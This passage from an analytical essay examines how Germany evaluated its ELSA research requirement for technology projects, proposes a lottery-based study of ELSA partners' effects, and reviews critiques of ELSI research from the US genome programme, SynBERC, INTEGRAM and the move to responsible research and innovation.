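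The centre's experience gives another reason to start early. Once a product had failed in a care home, winning back the staff's trust was very hard, even after the manufacturer had improved it. Fixing a product late may therefore not be enough, because the people who were supposed to use it may refuse to try it again.

Not all of these changes needed an ELSA partner. The antenna and the exoskeletons are examples of user testing, which a competent manufacturer would do anyway. The ministry defines integrated research as including both user involvement and ELSA, and the evaluators adopted this definition, so they could not separate the effects of the two. Stubbe's survey has the same weakness, since ordinary user testing would probably also lead to better interfaces. The employee monitoring in ErgoVR is better evidence for ELSA, because a tool can be comfortable and easy to use and still serve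 the wrong purpose.

### Discourse projects

Discourse projects have no device to improve, so they need a different test. Fraunhofer ISI's *Evaluation of the funding instrument of discourse projects* covers projects the ministry funded between 2004 and 2012. It does not cover later projects, including those funded up to 2021.

The projects aimed to open communication between scientists and the public, encourage an inclusive discussion of the good and bad effects of life-science research, and enable people to take part in it. Some developed new methods for debate, while others applied them, mostly with teenagers and young adults. Fraunhofer ISI describes these aims but does not give the evaluation's design or any findings on the projects' visibility or effects, so its description does not show whether the projects worked.

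The effect on participants would be fairly easy to test. A project that works with schools could draw lots to decide which classes take part this term and which next term. Before the second group starts, researchers could compare what pupils in the two groups know and how well they argue. It would be harder to establish whether the debates influenced any scientist or official. Someone would have to follow the recommendations after the project and record who received them, who replied and what they did.

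### What was missing from the evaluations

Surveying and interviewing grantees is a reasonable way to find out how a requirement works in practice, including whether help came too late, partners misunderstood each other, or applicants treated ELSA as a form to fill in. It provides much weaker evidence of whether the requirement improved the technology.

People tend to judge their own projects kindly. In the 2024 survey, 83% of the consortium leaders who answered considered their project successful or very successful in reaching its aims. In 2018, 86% of respondents said they had dealt with ELSA successfully, which is not very impressive by comparison and may only reflect how often grantees usually approve of their own work.

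Neither evaluation reports a comparison with similar projects that had no ELSA requirement. Hönicke and colleagues asked what would have happened without the grant, and almost 60% of respondents said that their part of the project would not have gone ahead. This is evidence that the money mattered. To learn whether the ELSA requirement mattered, the evaluators would have had to ask how the same funded project would have differed without it, and few grantees could answer that reliably.

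Nobody counted the designs that consortia changed or stopped because of ELSA work. The evaluators did not ask about this in their 2024 questionnaire, although their plan listed the effect of ELSA on innovations as something to examine. They did ask whether projects had changed their aims, and half of the project leaders said yes. But half of the written explanations mentioned the pandemic, and interviewees also blamed data-protection rules and immature technology. A count of changed aims would therefore be weak evidence of ELSA's effect unless it also recorded the reasons.

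### A better study

The ministry could build a better study into its next programme. All consortia would receive money to test their products with users and meet their legal obligations. A lottery would assign a full ELSA partner to half of them, while the other half could ask for occasional advice. Since both groups would do user testing, a difference between them would indicate what a full ELSA partner adds.

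The agency should hold the lottery when it invites applicants to turn their outlines into full proposals. If it waited until the grants began, the consortia would already have planned much of the design. Even the proposal stage is a little late by Stubbe's standards, because he wants ELSA questions to influence the original idea.

Each consortium would first record its main design decisions, such as what data the system collects, who can switch it off and whom it is for. It would then log every major change, with the date, the reason and who suggested it. The log would have to include dropped features and abandoned projects. Independent assessors would judge the first and last designs without knowing which group a consortium belonged to. They would need to see both, because a team that thought carefully about ethics before applying may have little left to change. Three years later, the assessors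 would check whether anyone was using the product and what had gone wrong.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 20% of the consortia with occasional advice made a major change for ethical, legal or social reasons. If a full ELSA partner raised this to 40%, the study would need about 80 consortia in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the partner raised it only to 30%, the study would need about 290 in each group. The programme that Hönicke and colleagues evaluated funded 201 consortia, so a study of that size could detect a large effect but would probably miss a modest one.

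A cheaper study could examine projects that have already finished. Independent reviewers would take a random sample, compare each proposal with the final report, and ask the partners to explain every major difference. Without a comparison group, the reviewers could not tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway. But the ministry would at least learn how often its grantees changed or abandoned a design for ethical, legal or social reasons.

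## The case that it changes little, and the replies

Some critics of ELSA research object to its purpose, so better evaluations would not satisfy them. If a trial found that ELSA partners make care robots easier to live with, these critics would still ask who decided that care homes needed robots. German researchers have made several of the objections, but the most detailed evidence comes from the United States, and the fullest replies from Norway and the Netherlands.

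### Serving the project

In the preface to *Fremde Wissenschaft* (2012), which she researched at a Berlin centre for literary and cultural research, Birgit Griesecke notes growing criticism of the subservience (*Dienstbarkeit*) of ELSI research. She and Werner Kogge also object to its narrow range. They want to rename the field C-ELSI, with a C for "cultural", so that researchers study what a technology means to people as well as whether society will tolerate it. Griesecke's example is prenatal testing. An ELSA project on a blood test for Down's syndrome might cover consent, counselling and cost, whereas she uses the philosophy of language to examine how people talk about such tests.

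Griesecke also criticises the fixed division of roles, in which humanities scholars study natural scientists and never the reverse. She doubts that scholars whose job is to "translate" science can avoid trailing behind it. In *Zwischen Technikentwicklung und Techniknutzung* (2020), Lindemann, Fritz-Hoffmann and colleagues discuss the paradoxes that ELSI researchers have to handle between the development of a technology and its use. The ministry's own aims create a tension, since it expects an ELSA partner both to question a device and to help it succeed.

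The objection depends on the difference between acceptance and acceptability. People accept a technology if they buy it, use it or put up with it. A technology is acceptable if the people it affects have good reasons to agree to it. Surveys and user tests measure acceptance, while judging acceptability requires arguments about rights, risks and who gains or loses. People might accept a technology that isn't acceptable, for example if residents of a care home enjoy talking to a robot that passes their conversations to advertisers. Armin Grunwald, who heads the technology assessment institute ITAS and the German parliament's office for technology assessment, gives a possible example of the reverse in *Das Soziale in ELSI*, an episode of the podcast ELSI im Gespräch. When parliament settled the routes of new power lines, there was an outcry in the communities along them. Grunwald says that such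 structures may not be dangerous but can still disturb people's habits and sense of home. The outcry showed that the communities didn't accept the lines, but not whether the lines were justified.

German funders and researchers often aim for public acceptance of new technology. The ministry wanted acceptance for biotechnology in 2001, and the 2024 evaluation counted acceptance as a success. *Soziale Implikationen bei der digitalen Vernetzung der geriatrischen Versorgung* (Enste and Cramer, 2021) presents ELSI research as a way to adapt digital health products to the people who use them. That work is useful, but it does not examine whether the products should be made.

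Grunwald's partial answer is that researchers should find out early who is likely to lose from a technology, so that someone can help them in time. His example is the many German factory workers who lost their jobs to industrial robots in the late 1980s and 1990s. Who loses is a question about acceptability, though he adds that stark divisions between winners and losers endanger acceptance too. The two aims therefore overlap when the losers are numerous enough to cause trouble. A funder interested only in acceptance would have little reason to study losers who are few or unlikely to protest.

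Critics in the United States have made a harsher version of the charge. According to Zwart and colleagues, Michael Yesley argued in 2008 that the American ELSI programme existed to advance genetics, avoided topics such as biological warfare and the priority given to genetics in research budgets, and had little influence on policy. Zwart and colleagues reply that the field has produced very critical books, including Lily Kay's study of the links between molecular genetics and the American military. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody asked hard questions, but it does not show that anyone in charge of the research acted on the answers.

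American ELSI research has had more influence than Yesley allows. Dolan and colleagues credit it with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. It also informed an advisory report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. These results concern what employers, insurers and patent holders may do with genetic knowledge, and neither required the genome project to change its aims. They are therefore consistent with the view that the field deals only with the consequences of research, but protecting people from genetic discrimination is still a considerable achievement.

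The German evidence on political influence is anecdotal. Gen-ethisches Netzwerk, a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes Tannert looking back on a citizens' conference. The citizens' statement was due to go to a parliamentary commission on law and ethics in medicine and to members of two committees. Tannert said members of parliament had told him, "You can talk all you like, but we decide," and he did not expect the statement to affect any decision.

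### Paid by the same source

An ELSA researcher who depends on a technology's funder may avoid questions that the funder would dislike. The best-documented dispute about this was in the United States in 1996. The genome project's ELSI working group, which included experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine, helped to steer the grants and developed policy options. Early that year Francis Collins, who ran the genome centre at the National Institutes of Health, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, a law professor and the group's chair, resigned in February. She accused the centre of interfering in the group's budget and position statements, and Collins of starting to "stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member. Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to have some limits because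 it was not a free-standing commission.

The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be independent of the centre. He also thought it absurd to spend 95% of the money on mapping genes and 5% on the social consequences when diagnosis was so far ahead of treatment. "What about 50:50?" he asked. The larger share would not have solved Andrews's problem, because Collins could still have vetoed a plan.

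Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy then commissioned an outside review. The reviewers concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for a single body, and recommended one committee to oversee the grants and another, under the health secretary, to work on policy. The group's remaining members resigned. Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group whose agenda conflicted with the institutes' priorities, or that the review may simply have moved the group's policy work to other bodies. They add that few of those bodies were truly independent of the institutes either.

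Andrews also reported that James Watson, who had created the programme, supposedly said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". This account is second-hand and comes from someone in open conflict with the centre. In print, Watson argued in 1992 for thinking about the project's social outcomes from the start.

The 1996 dispute concerned an advisory group, and the research grants continued afterwards. Whether the money also influenced the grantees is a separate question. By one count, the genome project spent $125 million on ELSI research in 13 years, and the bioethicist Art Caplan called the programme a "Full Employment Act for bioethicists". Langdon Winner, a political theorist, told Congress in 2003 that people who study the ethics of new technologies tend to drift towards "the more comfortable, even trivial questions". The philosopher Philip Kitcher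 made a similar criticism in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001).

Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014), in *We have never been ELSI researchers*, reply that neither Winner nor Kitcher supplied evidence. Winner was probably right if he meant that some ELSI projects were tame, but this is true of any field. To show that ELSI research in general was tame, he needed to examine a representative part of it, which he did not do. The reply is fair, but it leaves the question open because a list of critical books is not a representative sample either. A sample of publications would also leave out the questions that researchers decided not to propose.

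Germany's standing priority for the life sciences partly solves the problem of dependence, because its grantees can conclude that a technology is a bad idea without putting a technical partner's grant at risk. But the same ministry promotes the technologies, suggests the topics and decides whether to issue another call, so an ethicist who expects to apply again in three years has some reason to soften any criticism.

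The ministry does pay for criticism of its own practice. It funded the projects in which Griesecke and Kogge developed their critique of ELSI, and later INTEGRAM, a study of the problems with integrated research. This criticism is fairly easy to tolerate, because it leads to requests for better ELSA funding. A grantee who advised the ministry to stop funding a whole line of technology would test its tolerance more.

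The American ethicist Eric Juengst accepted a limit of this sort. As Myskja and colleagues report, he thought a programme for socially responsible genomics could not fund research that questioned the genome project itself, but pointed out that anyone was free to do such research with other money. His answer works only if other money is available. For German researchers, the obvious source is the German Research Foundation, where researchers rather than ministry officials select the projects.

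### Unequal partners

The anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett thought ELSI research was too far from the laboratory. They claimed that the genome project's funders had agreed to support it only if it stayed "downstream", studying social consequences and leaving the science alone. In 2006 they began an alternative, which they called "post-ELSI", at SynBERC, an American research centre for synthetic biology. Rabinow headed a division there called Human Practices, in which social researchers and biologists were supposed to work as equals.

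The experiment failed. In *Tücken der interdisziplinären Zusammenarbeit* (Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, 2013), a German review of Rabinow and Bennett's book about it, Anne Bundschuh recounts that the biologists were reluctant to collaborate and sometimes openly hostile. They expected the social researchers to learn to understand biology but made no similar effort in return. In March 2010 Rabinow lost his position as head of the division, which was then renamed. He and Bennett concluded that where one side has much more power, collaboration will almost certainly fail without fundamental changes. Their account covers only one centre and comes from the people who lost the argument, so other explanations are possible, including personal ones. But a similar imbalance exists in German consortia, where the engineers usually lead and the ELSA partner joins them.

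A group of researchers based in Britain took up the term in a 2012 manifesto. They complained that technical projects cast social scientists as "joyless, humourless" naysayers who work out the consequences of other people's inventions. They argued that technical and social questions are too closely connected to divide the work this way, and that social scientists and technical researchers should experiment with ways of working together.

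Myskja and colleagues in Norway think this misrepresents the history of the field. Ethicists had already learned to work with doctors on practical problems in medicine before the genome project began, and collaboration was part of ELSI research from the start. In their account, the field gradually added new methods, including work inside laboratories. They also point out that the critics contradict each other, since the manifesto complains that ELSI researchers always say no, while Winner complained that people in bioethics "rarely say 'no'".

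Both complaints could be partly right. A researcher with no say over a project's aims may object to many details but never to the project itself. The Norwegian reply also does little to explain what went wrong at SynBERC. Even if ELSI researchers have always collaborated, they may have done so as junior partners.

The more important part of the reply concerns funding. Myskja and colleagues report that some Norwegian calls, influenced by post-ELSI ideas, asked exclusively for "experiments of collaboration", for instance by requiring an ELSA work package in every scientific project. This excluded researchers who wanted to analyse a technology from outside, for example with Kantian ethics or from the perspective of a minority. Myskja and both colleagues had received grants under such calls, so their criticism did not come from being denied funding. They want funders to supplement integrated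 projects with independent outside scrutiny.

### What INTEGRAM found

The ministry funded INTEGRAM from 2016 to 2019 to study how integrated research works in human–technology interaction and what limits it. The partners were ethicists and social scientists in Tübingen, lawyers in Berlin and innovation researchers at Fraunhofer ISI. Fraunhofer ISI's *Integrated research* describes the purpose of integration as making technology more reflexive, ethically sensitive and economically promising. The Tübingen team argued in *Re-thinking technology development* that better methods would not be enough without a critical look at the aims, structures and limits of such projects.

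The team presented its results in January 2019 to 45 people from research, companies, medicine and welfare organisations. Gressel and Orlowski (2019), in *Integrierte Technikentwicklung*, summarise the main obstacles:

- Technical projects now commonly include an ELSA partner, but their work plans leave hardly any practical room for working together.
- Partners have to research the relevant ethical and social questions before they can integrate the answers, and by then the project is under way.
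- Nobody has a clear standard for good integration, and it can conflict with a discipline's own standards. A sociologist trained to keep value judgements out of research may have to make them.
- Funding ends with the project, so the partners have little chance to keep using what they learned.

The project's handbook offers help with planning and cooperation, but Gressel and Orlowski say that consortia cannot solve such structural problems themselves. The University of Tübingen's *Zukunftsimpulse zur Weiterentwicklung integrierter Technikentwicklung* (2019) records further complaints that the workshop's participants made from their own experience. They said that ELSA partners usually join after the application is finished, that activities to help the team communicate are the first candidates for cuts, and that many calls and projects concentrate on producing a demonstrator, a working model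 of the device. They wanted grants of at least four years, short preliminary projects to settle on an aim, and some projects led by the ELSA partner, in which the solution might not be technical.

These ideas came from discussion groups, and the participants did not vote on them. They are still useful evidence because many of the people complaining did this work for a living and had no obvious reason to portray it as futile.

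They also help show whether a partner inside the consortium can recommend stopping the project. An ethicist is free to write that the device should not exist, but has usually joined a team whose application promises that device, and colleagues on fixed-term contracts depend on the grant. The workshop's participants asked funders to accept results that contradict a project's expectations and not to treat such projects automatically as failures, which suggests that funders do not yet do this reliably. Gressel and Orlowski report no case of a consortium that stopped on its ELSA partner's advice.

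The partner could more realistically recommend stopping during a preliminary project, before anyone has promised a demonstrator. Later, it would help if the partner could report directly to the funder and the team kept its funding long enough to try something else. Without these protections, the partner is more likely to suggest changes that let the team keep its device, as in the virtual-reality project that altered features over concerns about employee surveillance.

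### From ELSA to responsible research and innovation

The European Union tried to address some of these complaints by changing the label. In its Horizon 2020 research programme, responsible research and innovation (RRI) largely replaced ELSA. René von Schomberg, a philosopher at the European Commission and a leading advocate of the new term, said RRI treats ethics "as a stimulus, not as an obstacle". He thought ELSA was mainly about unwanted effects, and wanted researchers to begin instead with the benefits a society hopes to gain from a technology and to follow it from the laboratory through to production and sale.

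RRI was also supposed to broaden the work. Critics had accused ELSA researchers of concentrating on medicine, privacy and individual autonomy, and of letting the scientists they studied set their agenda. Others saw ELSA as a mere add-on. Forsberg (2015), in *ELSA and RRI*, reports the charge that ELSA was funded as a public relations move, to keep its researchers busy and critical groups away. Under RRI, responsibility was meant to be part of all research, including that done by companies.

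Zwart and colleagues find little new in RRI's methods. RRI researchers are supposed to anticipate problems, involve the people concerned, reflect on their own assumptions and respond to what they learn, and ELSA researchers were already trying to do this. The main change was in purpose, as the Commission linked RRI to jobs, growth and European competitiveness. It also gave companies a larger part. In the Dutch version, the funder told applicants to work with industry and listed in advance the issues they should address.

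RRI could therefore make the problem of service worse. Zwart and colleagues warn that closer ties to industry may silence critical outsiders, and that researchers who help develop an innovation become partly responsible for it. They also expect some benefits, because working with companies and innovation researchers could draw attention to the wider economy, which ELSA case studies tended to neglect.

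The change also threatened separate ELSA funding. One proposal in an expert report for the Commission was to apply RRI criteria to all existing EU research programmes without new money for RRI. Norway's ELSA programme was closing after 12 years, and Forsberg asked whether its researchers would become facilitators who help scientists reflect, and whether they were qualified for that. Germany has kept a separate ELSA priority in the life sciences, so its researchers have not faced quite the same choice.

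### Where the sides part

Supporters and critics agree on more than they appear to. Hardly anyone defends ELSA work that begins after the engineers have finished, and Stubbe, who makes the case for integration, also rejects research that merely legitimises a technology. They disagree about what the work is for. An ELSA partner who persuades a team to abandon its robot has used up a grant without producing anything if the aim is a better product, but may have done the most valuable work in the programme if the aim is independent scrutiny. A funder who wants both has to decide in advance how to treat that case, because the consortium will plan around the decision.

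They also disagree about how closely researchers should work with scientists. Zwart and colleagues argue that working near scientists makes criticism more precise and better informed, especially if the scientists can comment on drafts. They admit the danger of "going native", but think that dialogue can allow researchers to stay close and keep their intellectual autonomy. Myskja and colleagues are less confident and want outside scrutiny as well. The failure at SynBERC suggests a worse possibility, that a researcher can move into the laboratory and still have no influence.

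In this dispute, closeness to the laboratory is often confused with dependence on its money. Andrews's group did not work in a laboratory, but it was subject to Collins's veto. Conversely, an ethicist could work with engineers every day while drawing a salary from a university or a separate fund that the project's leaders do not control. This would remove the most direct financial pressure, but not loyalty to colleagues or the reluctance to tell people one has worked with for two years that they should stop. A funder could study how much these weaken a researcher's judgement by having an outsider review the same project and comparing the two verdicts.

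Grunwald says that researchers can explain a conflict between values, such as cost and good care, but that democratically legitimate institutions have to decide it. On that view, an independent critic has no more right than an embedded one to stop a technology. The independent critic's advantage is that a parliament or ministry can hear the case against a project from someone who does not need the project to continue.
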